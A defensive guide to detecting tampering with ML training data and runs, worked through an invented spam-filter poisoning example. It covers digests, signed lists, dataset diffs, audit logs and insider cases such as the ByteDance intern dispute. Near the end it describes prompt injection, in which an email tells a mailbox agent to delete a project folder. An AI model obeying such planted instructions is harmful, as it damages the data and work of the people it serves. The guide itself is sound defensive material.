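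Stragglers are common. Lin and colleagues examined 3,079 language-model training jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 graphics processors (GPUs). They simulated how long each job would have taken if all its processors had kept the same pace. By that measure, stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%. Faulty machines or software on individual processors caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, though these jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

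More often, engineers had divided the model unevenly between processors, or some processors had received longer texts than others. Part of the work in many language models grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can take 32 times as much computing as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. If the mail filter used such a model, a week of unusually long messages could slow it down even if the row count stayed the same. Spam padded with extra words, as in the 2008 attack, would have the same effect unless the program cut every message to a fixed length.

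Amazon's engineers put more emphasis on hardware. In *Guard*, Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026) describe machines that pass standard health checks but slow down during real work. This difference in emphasis may be partly due to screening, since ByteDance already ran health checks on its machines. Software can cause delays of a similar size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 GPUs, describes several such software problems that occurred while training a 102-billion-parameter language model.

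| Ordinary cause | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU heats up from 50°C to 77°C | Its clock speed falls from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz | Liu and colleagues |
| A network adapter fails and traffic takes another route | Each step takes 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| Unsuitable settings for the main processors | Training is up to 15% slower | Liu and colleagues |
| Processors pause to free memory at different moments | Coordinating the pauses improved one job's speed by 12.6% | Lin and colleagues |
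| Two parts of the program use different number formats | Fixing this made training 13.7% faster | Lablup |
| Processes compete for access to stored data | Start-up takes more than 8 hours | Lablup |

Other people's jobs can also slow a run if they share its machines or network. Lin and colleagues saw no such delays at ByteDance, where each job had exclusive use of its GPUs, but they note that an earlier study of a shared cluster found them.

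Large clusters lose roughly 40% of jobs before completion, according to *GPUAlert* (2026), a preprint about a tool for diagnosing failed jobs. A failed job can leave several short runs in the records, and so can a scheduler that restarts it automatically. Lablup describes 12 such series of restarts, with 73 attempts in total, usually about 11 minutes apart. Someone looking for sabotage might find a series like this suspicious, especially if it happened overnight.

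These figures come mostly from jobs much larger than the mail filter's, and a run on eight processors has fewer parts that can go wrong. They still suggest how much ordinary variation a team may face before it has dealt with its slow machines. Amazon reports that Guard reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%. With variation of 20%, a run that is 2% too long would not stand out.

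Having 200 models to compare helps the company. A library update or a storage problem would probably slow many training runs at once. If only the mail filter slows down, the team should look first at its data, its code and the machines it used.

### When a 200-minute run takes 260

Suppose one Sunday's run takes 260 minutes. The team first checks the number of rows and finds that the dataset has grown by 10%, to 1,100,000 messages, because the company collected more mail than usual. The program should therefore take 6,600 steps, which matches the records. At the usual speed, those steps would take 220 minutes.

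The remaining 40 minutes must come from waiting or from slower steps. The run started on time, but the average step took 2.35 seconds instead of 2. The records for each processor show that one of the eight was working at 85% of its normal speed. Because the training is synchronous, that one processor slows down the whole run:

$$\frac{200 \times 1.10}{0.85} \approx 259 \text{ minutes}.$$

That leaves one minute, which is well within ordinary variation, so there is no unexplained time. (If the processors could share the work freely, a single slow one would have added only about 4 minutes to the 220.)

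The team should still find out why the processor was slow. A hot GPU lowers its clock speed, so temperature and clock records may show whether heat was the cause. But a background job can slow training by a similar amount. The mildest one in Lin and colleagues' experiment made training take 1.16 times as long, almost the same as running one processor at 85% speed. If the processor was cool and running at its normal clock speed, the team should look for another program on it.

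Now suppose an insider adds 20,000 mislabelled messages to an ordinary week's data instead of changing existing labels. The dataset grows by 2% and the run takes 204 minutes. If clean runs vary by about 3 minutes either way, nobody would have reason to investigate the extra 4. But a team that expected 1,000,000 rows and counted 1,020,000 would notice the difference before spending anything on training.

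### How much weight to give an unusual time

An unusual elapsed time is a reason to check the other records, but by itself it is weak evidence of tampering. Lin and colleagues' account of a monitoring system at ByteDance supports this. The system alerts engineers when an important job slows down significantly and shows them which processors are behind. In its first month, the problems it helped to find included three cases of faulty machines, one of uneven text lengths and one of badly divided work. The company can likewise send most of its timing alerts to the engineers who look after the machines.

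A wrong number of steps deserves more attention. If the approved settings and row count require 6,000 steps and the program took 5,700, the data, settings or code differ from what the team approved. An engineer may have changed a setting and forgotten to mention it, but a hot processor can't cause this discrepancy. A wrong step count is the most useful sign of changed code in timing records, although it won't reveal code that alters labels without changing the number of messages.

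An insider who can edit the training program can make it report 6,000 steps regardless of how many it took. The team should therefore take the elapsed time from the cluster's scheduler, which starts and stops the jobs. Anyone who can edit the training program should have no access to the scheduler's records. If the program reports 6,000 steps at 2 seconds each, which would take 200 minutes, but the scheduler shows a run of 190 minutes, at least one of the records is wrong.

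These records can help most with detecting unscheduled runs. If someone trains a poisoned filter on Wednesday night, the extra run may be hard to see in the company's total computing, because with 200 models that each use as much as the mail filter, it would add only 0.5% to the week's processor-hours. But a list of individual runs has a separate entry for it, with a start time and an account name, and the team can ask which approved job it belongs to. Automatic restarts would make this check tedious unless the scheduler links each new attempt to the job it repeats.

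## Detecting unauthorised changes to training data

A training run can take the right number of steps at the usual speed and still learn from altered data. The Saturday change is much easier to see in the stored data, where 20,000 records differ from Friday's, than in the mail filter's accuracy or running time. To detect it, the team needs to compare the stored data with a reliable record of Friday's data before Sunday's training.

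### Digests and signed lists

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. Changing a record's label from "spam" to "not spam" gives the record a very different digest.

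For the mail filter, the check could work like this:

1. On Friday evening, the team freezes the data as a dataset version, a fixed state with its own name.
2. A program computes a digest for each record from the message's identifier, text and label.
3. The program writes all the identifiers and digests into a list, along with the name of the version.
4. A separate account signs the list.
5. On Sunday, the training program checks the signature and the version name, recomputes every digest and compares it with the list. It stops if any record is different, missing or new.

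A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Without one, an insider who changed the labels could also recompute the digests to match. The people who can edit the data should therefore not be able to use the secret key. The signature should cover the whole list, because if each record were signed separately, an insider could delete some records and the remaining signatures would still be valid. The program checks the version name because an insider could restore last month's data along with its list, which still has a valid signature.

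After the Saturday change, 20,000 digests would fail to match and Sunday's run would not start. A single false label would also stop the run. Accuracy tests are less sensitive because they detect only changes that do measurable damage. The 48 relabelled recordings in Dahme's experiment didn't show in overall accuracy, but they would have changed 48 digests. Dahme considers digests of the label files only a partial defence against backdoors, whose triggers may be in the recordings themselves. For the same reason, the mail filter's digests should cover the text as well as the label.

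If the team signed the list on Sunday morning instead of Friday evening, the list would include the false labels and the check would pass. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, discusses the same problem for finished models. It recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking it just before use, since an insider could tamper with it between training and publication.

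Altered training code could still relabel messages after the check. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record for each training run that includes the dataset's version and digest, the code, the settings and the software environment. Saved models need protection too. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview from the Open Source Security Foundation, the engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, a saved state from which a job can restart. The jobs continued from the damaged checkpoint and produced less accurate models.

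Computing the digests takes little time for a dataset of this size. If the messages take up 10 gigabytes and the program hashes 500 megabytes a second, the check adds 20 seconds to a 200-minute run. At the same speed, 100 terabytes would take more than two days. CoSAI therefore suggests computing the digests of separate files in parallel and dividing very large files into parts.

### Locating a change with a digest tree

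A single digest for the whole dataset would show that something had changed but not where. A digest tree, also called a Merkle tree, can show both. The program first computes a digest $\ell_i$ for each record. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$\ell_i = H(\text{id}_i \,\|\, \text{text}_i \,\|\, \text{label}_i), \qquad p = H(\ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. It pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one digest, the root, is left. For 1,000,000 records this takes 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

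One false label changes the digest of its record and the 20 digests above it, including the root. To find the record, the team compares the tree it saved on Friday with a new one. The roots differ, so the team looks at the two digests below the root, follows the one that has changed, and reaches the altered record after 20 such steps. This works only if the team kept the whole tree, because the old root alone would only show that something had changed.

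In Dahme's design, the training program compares the root with a signed copy before loading any data and aborts if they differ. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes another use, which is to prove that a particular document belongs to a dataset without revealing the rest. For the mail filter, the proof would consist of the record's digest and 20 others.

The tree saves little work when both versions are on the same disk, because a computer can compare two lists of a million digests in seconds. It helps more when the copies are in different places or the dataset is very large. If the team groups the records by source and week, each group has its own branch, so a changed branch shows which source and week to examine. Without these groups, inserting one message near the beginning would shift all the later ones into new pairs and change most of the tree.

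### The agencies' recommendations

The NSA's joint guidance with other agencies recommends digests for data both in storage and in transit. It says organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises it later should sign the revision. It also recommends a signed, append-only record of changes, which lets people add entries but not remove them. The aim is to prevent any single person or system from altering the data undetected.

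If someone permanently updates a record, the database should keep the old entry and add a new one documenting the change. The Saturday change would then leave 20,000 new entries beside the originals, so the team could easily restore the old labels. The guidance allows for organisations having to delete old material. If the mail company discards old messages every week, it should record each deletion as a change too.

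The guidance also says to verify the database's certificate whenever a training run accesses the data. If this check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications.

For data that a company downloads, the guidance recommends that whoever compiles the list of web addresses attach a digest to each item. Downloaders can then discard any item that doesn't match its digest. This would defeat an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images on it, as long as the digests were made before the purchase.

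The agencies also want signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge. Dahme explains that someone could save signed lists today and forge false ones once such a computer exists. This matters most for records that must stay trustworthy for many years. For a filter that the company replaces every Sunday, keeping the signing key away from the data engineers is more urgent.

### Comparing two dataset versions

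Suppose the company had no Friday freeze and signed the data on Sunday morning, after the false labels were in place. The digests would match, but the team could still compare the new version with last week's. A program would match the records by identifier and count those added, deleted and edited. It would count label changes separately in each direction. The program would need the old data, because nobody can recover an old label from a digest of the whole record.

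In this illustration, the company replaces 50,000 of its 1,000,000 messages each week and normally corrects about 300 labels.

| Change since last week | Usual week | Week of the Saturday change |
|---|---|---|
| Messages added | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Messages deleted | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Message texts edited | 0 | 0 |
| Labels changed from "spam" to "not spam" | 150 | 20,150 |
| Labels changed from "not spam" to "spam" | 150 | 150 |

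The total number of label changes is 68 times the usual figure, and 99% of the changes go in one direction. This pattern is clearly abnormal, even without a statistical test.

The direction of the changes can also expose much smaller edits. If ordinary corrections were independent and equally likely to go either way, 100 extra false labels would give 250 changes in one direction and 150 in the other. By the same calculation as in the paired comparison of models, the result is

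$$\frac{250-150}{\sqrt{250+150}} = 5,$$

which chance would almost never produce. These 100 labels are only 0.01% of the dataset, far too few to affect the accuracy score visibly.

Real corrections are less regular. An employee may find 400 copies of a newsletter mislabelled "spam" and fix them all in one afternoon, so the team should base its limits on its own records from past weeks. If small one-way changes continue for several weeks, the cumulative-sum rule can add them up, as it does with small drops in accuracy.

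Totals can also hide a change in who supplies the data or labels. Suppose a company still receives 50,000 new messages a week, but one source's share suddenly rises from its usual 2% to 8%. Someone may be flooding that source with poisoned messages. An annotator whose name appears on 98% of the week's label changes, instead of the usual 5%, also deserves attention. Investigators would need to check the audit logs to see whether that person made the changes.

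An insider might avoid the count of changed labels by deleting 20,000 messages and adding them again with new identifiers and the opposite labels. The program would then count 20,000 extra deletions and 20,000 extra additions. The team can detect this by keeping a second digest of each message's text alone and looking for texts that reappear with a different label. Altering a few characters in each message would prevent an exact match, so the team also needs to search for near-copies.

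Sometimes a team can't see the other version, for example because a supplier won't share it. *Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that compares datasets using compact fingerprints. It uses a method called MinHash to estimate the overlap between two datasets, which is the number of records they share as a proportion of all the different records in either. If each record includes its label, consecutive versions of the mail data normally overlap by about 90%. The Saturday change would reduce this to about 87%. The team might then question the supplier, but the drop wouldn't show that all the extra changes were from "spam" to "not spam".

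### When a change is unauthorised

A change is unauthorised if it breaks the company's rules for changing data, whatever the reason for it. In practice, the team can check for four things:

- Nobody approved a request for the change.
- The change came by the wrong route, such as a direct edit to the database instead of the labelling tool.
- The wrong account made the change, for example an import job that should only add messages but also altered labels.
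- The change went further than the approval. Someone had permission to correct 200 labels from one newsletter and changed 20,000.

A program can check most of this if each approved request specifies the records or source involved, the permitted direction, the maximum number of changes and an expiry date. The program subtracts the approved changes from the difference between the two versions and reports the rest. If approved requests cover 290 of the 20,300 label changes, the program reports the other 20,010, which include the Saturday change and ten corrections that somebody forgot to register.

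Those ten corrections are unauthorised but harmless. Harmful changes can also be authorised, since an annotator may deliberately mislabel messages they were assigned, or a manager may approve a request without looking at it. At a minimum, someone other than the requester should look at a sample of the records before approving a large change.

### Whether to block the change or send an alert

If a change to the data looks suspicious, the company can send an alert and train anyway, or it can block the run. Blocking is safer if the change is malicious, but it keeps last week's filter in service. If one dataset version in 50 contained a correction that nobody had registered, a strict rule would block an average of four of the company's 200 weekly runs, and people would soon get used to overriding it.

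An alert lets training continue, which for the mail filter wastes only about 27 processor-hours if the run is unnecessary, but the company then relies on someone to read the alert before the new model goes into service. If the alert arrives on a Sunday when nobody is on duty, the only remaining protection may be the accuracy threshold, which the poisoned filter fails by just 0.05 points.

A mismatch with the signed list should always block training. Nobody has a good reason to edit a frozen version, and if a failing disk has corrupted the data, the company shouldn't train on it either. For changes between weekly versions, the team could send an alert at 600 unexplained label changes and block training at 3,000. These illustrative limits are two and ten times the usual weekly total.

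Instead of cancelling the run, the team can train on this week's messages but use last week's labels for the disputed records. At worst, it loses a few hundred genuine corrections until someone has checked them. This requires an intact copy of the earlier labels. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly recommends keeping versions of both data and models so that a team can return to a good one.

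The database could also block large edits, for instance by rejecting more than 500 label changes from one account without an approved request. That would have prevented the Saturday change. It would also delay an engineer who discovers on Friday evening that a new batch of 10,000 messages has the wrong labels and needs to correct them.

### Datasets that change all the time

Some datasets change every minute as users correct labels and new messages arrive. A fixed digest of the whole dataset is useless here because it would never match. The team can instead monitor the rate of each kind of change and the route it takes into the dataset.

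In the invented example, 300 label changes a week is just under two an hour, so an hourly count would reveal the Saturday change the same day, before any training. But a limit of 100 an hour would still allow 16,800 changes a week, so the team needs a weekly limit as well. The team could also allow only the labelling tool to change labels and only the mail collector to add messages. A change by any other route would then trigger an alert, even if it affected a single record.

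Digests still work for the parts of the data that should stay fixed, such as a message's text, even when its label may change. The training program can also record a digest of each batch when it uses the batch. If the team keeps old database entries, it can later work out exactly which data the model learned from.

Many teams with live data take a snapshot before each training run and sign it. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will be taken can tamper with the data just beforehand. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits that the snapshot captures before anyone corrects them. The NSA guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guidance recommends capturing the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them before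 the snapshot's release.

The mail company has a similar problem if every employee knows that the team freezes the data at six on Friday evening, because an insider could change the labels at half past five. Comparing the frozen data with last week's version before anyone signs the new data would reveal the change.

Data collected by a web crawler are harder to protect. According to the NSA guidance, there is no original, reviewed version to take digests from, and an honest website may change completely between visits. The guidance suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites.

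### Tools for signing models and datasets

The best-known free tool for this purpose is probably OpenSSF's model-signing library. According to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), the program computes a digest for each file in a model's folder, or for parts of large files, and signs the list of file names and digests. To verify the model, it checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed ones.

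Users can sign with their own keys, with certificates or with a hardware security device. The default option is Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, so there is no long-term key to steal. Sigstore also records each signing in an append-only public log. This lets the company discover a false list signed in its name, but only if someone watches the log.

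Signing tools are more advanced for models than for datasets. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. In the July 2026 interview, Maruseac still described dataset signing as a plan. He expected it to need few changes, because the library already treats a model as a collection of files. A team could probably sign a folder of training data with the present version, although the signed statement would describe it as a model. Dividing the data into many files, perhaps one for each source and week, would help the team locate a change. If all the labels were in one file, a mismatch would show only that the file had changed, not which labels.

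*AIBoMGen* (2026), a research tool, records the digests of datasets in a signed statement during training. Someone who later suspects tampering can submit a file, and the tool compares the file's digest with the recorded one.

Experiment-tracking software may also record a digest, but it may not be strong enough for security. The example in MLflow's documentation has eight characters. If these are hexadecimal digits, there are only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough that an insider could try variations of a poisoned dataset until one matched the original's digest. A digest this short is good enough to detect accidental or routine changes, but a check against sabotage needs the full digest. The team should also find out whether the software computes the digest from all the data or only some of it.

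### Innocent mismatches and poison that arrives with the data

A digest proves that data have changed but doesn't show the motive. If an engineer moves the messages to a new storage system that ends lines differently, all 1,000,000 digests may change even though the wording is the same. The team can avoid this false alarm by converting each message to a standard form before hashing it. Comparing the labels would also show that none had changed.

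Digests can't detect poisoning that happened before they were first recorded. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from agencies in eight countries, warns that digests and signatures verify data only against their source and can't reveal changes made before publication. The spam in the 2008 attack, for example, was already poisonous when it arrived. Even if a mail company had signed it on arrival and verified it before every training run, it would still have corrupted the filter.

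The 50,000 messages that the mail company adds each week have no earlier version for comparison, so the team has to judge them by their content. It checks what share of the messages comes from each source and how many labels differ from the output of last week's filter.

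## Using audit logs to trace changes and spot insiders

Comparing two versions of the mail filter's data shows that 20,000 labels changed, but not who changed them. To find that out, the company needs an audit log, a record of who did what to which object, when and from where. With a good log, the company can trace Sunday's low accuracy score back to the account that edited the labels. The log can also trigger an alert on Saturday afternoon, before any training. But it doesn't record what the person intended, and it may not show who was using the account.

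### What to record

Every audit log entry should record the time, the account, the action, the object, the machine the action came from, and whether it succeeded. The log should include refused attempts, because someone may try several ways to get access before one works. If each entry also includes the number of an approved request, a program can match edits with approvals. The clocks on all the machines need to be synchronised, or the team may put events in the wrong order.

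Some events need further fields:

| Event | Extra fields |
|---|---|
| Someone reads training or test data | Dataset version, number of records |
| Someone adds, edits or deletes data | Identifiers of the records, digests before and after |
| Someone changes a label | Old label, new label, tool used |
| Someone grants or removes a permission | Account affected, approver, expiry date |
| Someone changes code or settings | Old and new versions, reviewer |
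| A training run starts or stops | Run number, dataset version, code version, settings, scheduled job, account that started or stopped it |
| Someone releases a model | Digest of the model file, run number, test score, approver |
| Someone changes the logging | Old and new settings, any entries deleted, approver |

Logging reads matters most for the trusted test set, because an insider could train the filter on it. For training data, the team should log one entry per run, with the dataset version, which is nearly as useful as logging each record separately. The mail filter's program reads 1,000,000 messages three times a week. If all 200 of the company's models did the same, logging every record would produce 600 million entries a week, or about 300 gigabytes at 500 bytes each. Label edits are rare enough to log in full.

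### Logs that are off by default

A company that stores its data with a cloud provider may have no record of who read or replaced a file. The large providers automatically log administrative actions, such as creating a storage area or changing its permissions, but customers usually have to turn on logging for the files inside and pay to store those logs.

Amazon's CloudTrail does not log "data events" by default, including reads, writes and deletions of individual files in S3 storage. Google Cloud leaves its Data Access logs off for most services, with its BigQuery database as the main exception. Microsoft's Azure keeps logs of reads, writes and deletions in storage only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Providers can change these defaults, so the simplest way to check whether changes are being logged is to edit one record in a test dataset and look for that edit in the log.

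Even when these logs are on, they record only changes to whole files. If all the labels are in one file, the Saturday change appears as a single write, and the log doesn't show that 20,000 labels changed. The team needs the log of the labelling tool or the database for that detail, but PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, doesn't log successful edits unless someone turns this on.

### From an alert to an account

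Suppose the company had no signed list of its data that week, so Sunday's run used the false labels and the new model scored 96.5%. The team can trace the drop through a chain of identifiers:

1. The accuracy alert includes the digest of the model file, which matches the output of training run 8831.
2. The entry for the start of run 8831 gives the code version and dataset version 52.
3. The company froze version 51 at 08:00 the previous Sunday and version 52 at 08:00 this Sunday, so any edits that distinguish them happened between those times.
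4. The log lists the writes to the labels during that week, with the account that made each one.

Here is part of the log, with invented entries:

| Time | Account | Action | Object | Records | Source | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 6 March, 16:40:12 | annotator-12 | label.update | mail-labels | 14 | label-tool | 611 |
| Sat 7 March, 13:57:31 | eng-07 | credential.issue | svc-import | | laptop-114 | |
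| Sat 7 March, 14:02:05 | svc-import | label.update | mail-labels | 500 | laptop-114 | |
| Sat 7 March, 14:02:16 | svc-import | label.update | mail-labels | 500 | laptop-114 | |
| Sun 8 March, 08:00:00 | svc-train | run.start | run 8831, version 52 | 1,000,000 | scheduler | |
| Sun 8 March, 11:20:00 | svc-train | model.write | model from run 8831 | | cluster | |

The Saturday edits fill 40 entries of 500 labels each. This query adds up all successful label edits between the two versions:

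```sql
SELECT account, source, request_id,
       COUNT(*) AS writes,
       SUM(n_records) AS labels_changed
FROM audit_log
WHERE object = 'mail-labels'
  AND action = 'label.update'
  AND result = 'ok'
  AND event_time >= '2026-03-01 08:00'
  AND event_time <  '2026-03-08 08:00'
GROUP BY account, source, request_id
ORDER BY labels_changed DESC;
```

In the example, it returns four rows:

| Account | Source | Request | Writes | Labels changed |
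|---|---|---|---|---|
| svc-import | laptop-114 | none | 40 | 20,000 |
| annotator-12 | label-tool | 611 | 31 | 180 |
| annotator-05 | label-tool | 614 | 22 | 110 |
| annotator-09 | label-tool | none | 6 | 10 |

The first row is suspicious because the account `svc-import` belongs to the job that adds new mail, which has no reason to change labels. The edits also came from a laptop instead of a server, and nobody had approved them. Five minutes earlier, the account `eng-07` had obtained a login credential for `svc-import` on the same laptop. The edits therefore trace back to one engineer's account, though an intruder with that engineer's password could have left identical entries.

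The log contains 20,300 label changes in total, the same number that the team finds by comparing the two dataset versions. These counts should always match. If the log contained only 300 changes, someone would have made the other 20,000 by a route that the log didn't cover, or deleted the entries for them.

Teams often can't trace a training run to the data version it used, because many training programs load the latest data without recording its version. The team can estimate the version from the time of the run but can't prove it. If the training code changed the labels as it loaded them, the labels in storage will be intact and the log will have no suspicious writes. The team then uses the code version to find who edited the program and who reviewed the edit.

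### Rules that raise an alert by themselves

The company can set alerts for tampering before accuracy falls. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, Sotiropoulos recommends alerts for unusual access patterns and for updates to models or data made outside the normal process. Each of the rules below can trigger an alert without any other warning sign, but innocent activity will eventually trigger each one too.

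| Rule | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A write outside the approved route | The import account changes labels from a laptop | The labelling tool is broken and an engineer repairs the data by hand |
| A bulk edit without a request | One account changes more than 500 labels in a day | Someone fixes a mislabelled newsletter and forgets to register the correction |
| A run with no matching job | A mail filter trains on Wednesday night | An engineer is trying out a new setting |
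| Access unusual for the role | An annotator opens the trusted test set | The annotator is covering for a colleague on holiday |
| A gap in the log | The label database sends no entries for 40 minutes | The network failed or a disk filled up |

The Saturday change would break the first rule with its first write, at 14:02:05, and the second rule 11 seconds later, when the total reached 1,000 labels. Both breaches would occur about 21 hours before the model is ready to test. If the alert also suspended the account, the other 19,000 labels would stay unchanged.

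To notice a gap, the team needs to know when to expect entries. Each system can number its entries in order and send a short "still running" entry every minute, even if nothing has happened. If no entries arrive, the system or its logging has stopped, and if a number is missing, an entry got lost or someone removed it.

Rules about the process are more useful than rules about unusual behaviour. If engineers nearly always make changes by the approved route, a write by another route is rare and easy to check by asking whether anyone can explain it. People's habits are much less regular. If 300 accounts each did something unusual on one day in 100, the fourth rule would produce three alerts a day, and most would concern staff with new duties. The company could limit that rule to a few objects that hardly anyone should touch, such as the trusted test set, the signing key and the log itself.

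### Why insiders are hard to catch

An outsider may guess passwords, scan the network or log in from another country, all of which look different from ordinary work. An insider is harder to spot because they can log in normally, and if their job is to correct labels, a false correction produces the same kind of log entry as a true one.

An annotator could make 100 proper corrections a week and add 50 false ones through the labelling tool without triggering any of the five rules. The company could catch this by having a second annotator relabel a random sample of the changed messages without seeing the first annotator's answers. Because a third of the edits are false, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include several false ones. The second annotator's disagreement would not show whether the first was malicious or careless.

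A criminal case in Beijing shows the difference between finding what someone did and finding why. According to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a company told an engineer's department three times in the summer of 2024 to move its files to a new cluster, after which the department would lose access to the old one. In September the engineer logged in to the old cluster with his still-valid password. He used the highest administrator rights to run a command to delete another department's directory, then left for the day.

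Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after the command had destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models. The engineer said he had thought the data were no longer needed. Prosecutors argued that he was making room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's machines, and cited chat messages between the two as evidence. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

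The company had announced that his department would lose its access, so a simple rule that blocked later logins from that department, or at least set off an alert, might have limited the damage. A limit on bulk deletions could have stopped the command within minutes, though neither measure would have shown why he did it.

### Two-person approval and separation of duties

A log mostly helps after the event, so the company should also make it hard for one person to do damage alone. Two-person approval requires a second person to accept a requested change to the data before it takes effect. Separation of duties divides the steps of a process between people so that nobody controls both a step and the check on it.

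Whoever edits the mail filter's labels should not be able to change the test set, release the model or manage the log. Someone who could do all four could flip the labels, adjust the test set until the score returned to 97.0%, release the filter and delete the evidence from the log.

How well approval works depends on what the approver sees. If a request is described only as "fix newsletter labels", the approver has no way to check it. A better form would show how many labels would change in each direction, along with 50 randomly chosen messages from those affected. For the Saturday change, all 50 would be spam that somebody wanted to mark "not spam".

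These measures fail if two insiders work together or one person controls two accounts. They also take time, and a team of three can't separate every duty. Such a team should probably start by giving control of the log to someone outside the team. In an emergency, the company can let an engineer act without approval, as long as doing so triggers an immediate alert and someone else reviews the change the next working day.

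### Tracing shared accounts, automated jobs and AI agents to a person

An account name in the log is useful only if it identifies one person. If five engineers share the password to an account called `ml-admin`, the log can only narrow the Saturday change to those five. The engineers should log in under their own names and then take on the administrator role for a limited time, so that each entry records both the name and the role.

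Automated jobs use service accounts, such as `svc-import`, that belong to no individual. Each account should have a named owner, and each log entry should identify the job that caused it. If a scheduled import damages the data, the person responsible may be whoever last changed its code. If someone else uses the job's credential, as in the example, the crucial entry is the one that records the credential being issued. When a credential lasts for years and is stored in a settings file, anyone who can read the file can copy it without creating such an entry.

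When an AI coding agent edits files and runs commands under a developer's login, its log entries look like the developer's own. The company can give each agent a separate account and record who assigned the task, what the instructions were and who approved the result. The person who assigned the task remains answerable for it, as they would be for a script they had written.

An agent may also act on instructions that came from neither its user nor the company, which is called prompt injection. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and finds a message telling it to delete a project folder. They propose logging the evidence that would reveal each kind of attack, which here includes the text that the agent's tools return. Their proposal covers applications already in use, not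 attacks on training, but it applies easily to an agent that corrects labels in a mail dataset, since any spammer could send that agent instructions in an email. If the log held only the agent's edits, investigators might blame the developer for changes that a stranger's email caused.

### The ByteDance case

The dispute between ByteDance and its former intern Tian Keyu shows how important it can be to trace actions to a person. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. According to TechNode, the company said that official projects and other business were unaffected.

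By then a much larger version of the story was circulating on Chinese social media, claiming that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this version "seriously exaggerated", according to Mo and Goh of Reuters, but still sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and demanded a public apology.

A court has since ruled on part of this, ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit his wages. Bloomberg saw the decision, and 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays its account. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026). A finding of breach of contract doesn't by itself establish how long the interference lasted or how many jobs it affected.

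At first the parties disagreed about who had done it. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* quotes company insiders who said that Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. The article also repeats an unconfirmed report that training results rose and fell for no reason ByteDance's engineers could find.

In October 2026 Tian admitted that he had stopped another intern's program and that this was wrong. He said he had asked a GPT model to write code that would make the program stop or freeze. The dispute is now about how much he interfered. 虎嗅网 reports that Tian says he intervened only five times, by hand. A document by people who say they were affected alleges four months of interference with two projects, one of which used about a hundred processors. It also alleges that a model he released for internal testing wasn't the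 one his project had trained. Journalists checked the backgrounds of the document's three named witnesses. This makes it more credible that the witnesses worked there, but it doesn't confirm their allegations.

Good logs could settle much of this. If the scheduler recorded which person or process stopped each job, investigators could tell whether there were five interventions or four months of them. Release records linking each model to a training run would confirm or refute the allegation about the test model. The case also shows why a team should look beyond stored data. The accusations concern code and running jobs, so comparing dataset versions would have found nothing.

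### Protecting the log from the people it covers

An insider who can edit the audit log can remove entries or put a colleague's name on them. The label database should send each entry within seconds to a separate system where nobody on the training team can change or delete anything. For this purpose, cloud providers offer write-once storage, which blocks all deletions until a set date.

The log system can also link the entries with digests. If $e_t$ is the latest entry and $H$ a hash function, each new digest includes the one before:

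$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t).$$

Altering or removing a log entry changes every digest from that point on. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the system should regularly copy the latest digest to somewhere that person can't reach, such as another department's storage. If they then rewrote earlier entries, the recomputed digest wouldn't match the stored copy.

This protects entries only after they arrive. An administrator of the label database might switch off its logging for ten minutes, change the labels and switch it on again. The company should therefore log changes to the logging settings and watch for gaps in the log. Comparing dataset versions gives an independent check, because the labels will differ even if the log has no record of the change.

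### How long to keep entries, and privacy

The company should keep its logs for longer than it takes to discover an attack. With the earlier settings for the cumulative-sum rule, a lasting drop of 0.15 points takes about eight weeks to set off an alarm, so logs that expire after 30 days would usually be gone by then. False labels can also stay in the dataset for years and affect every model trained on it. One reasonable policy is to keep entries about data until a year after the last model that used the data is retired, which leaves time for investigations. Entries for ordinary reads can expire sooner.

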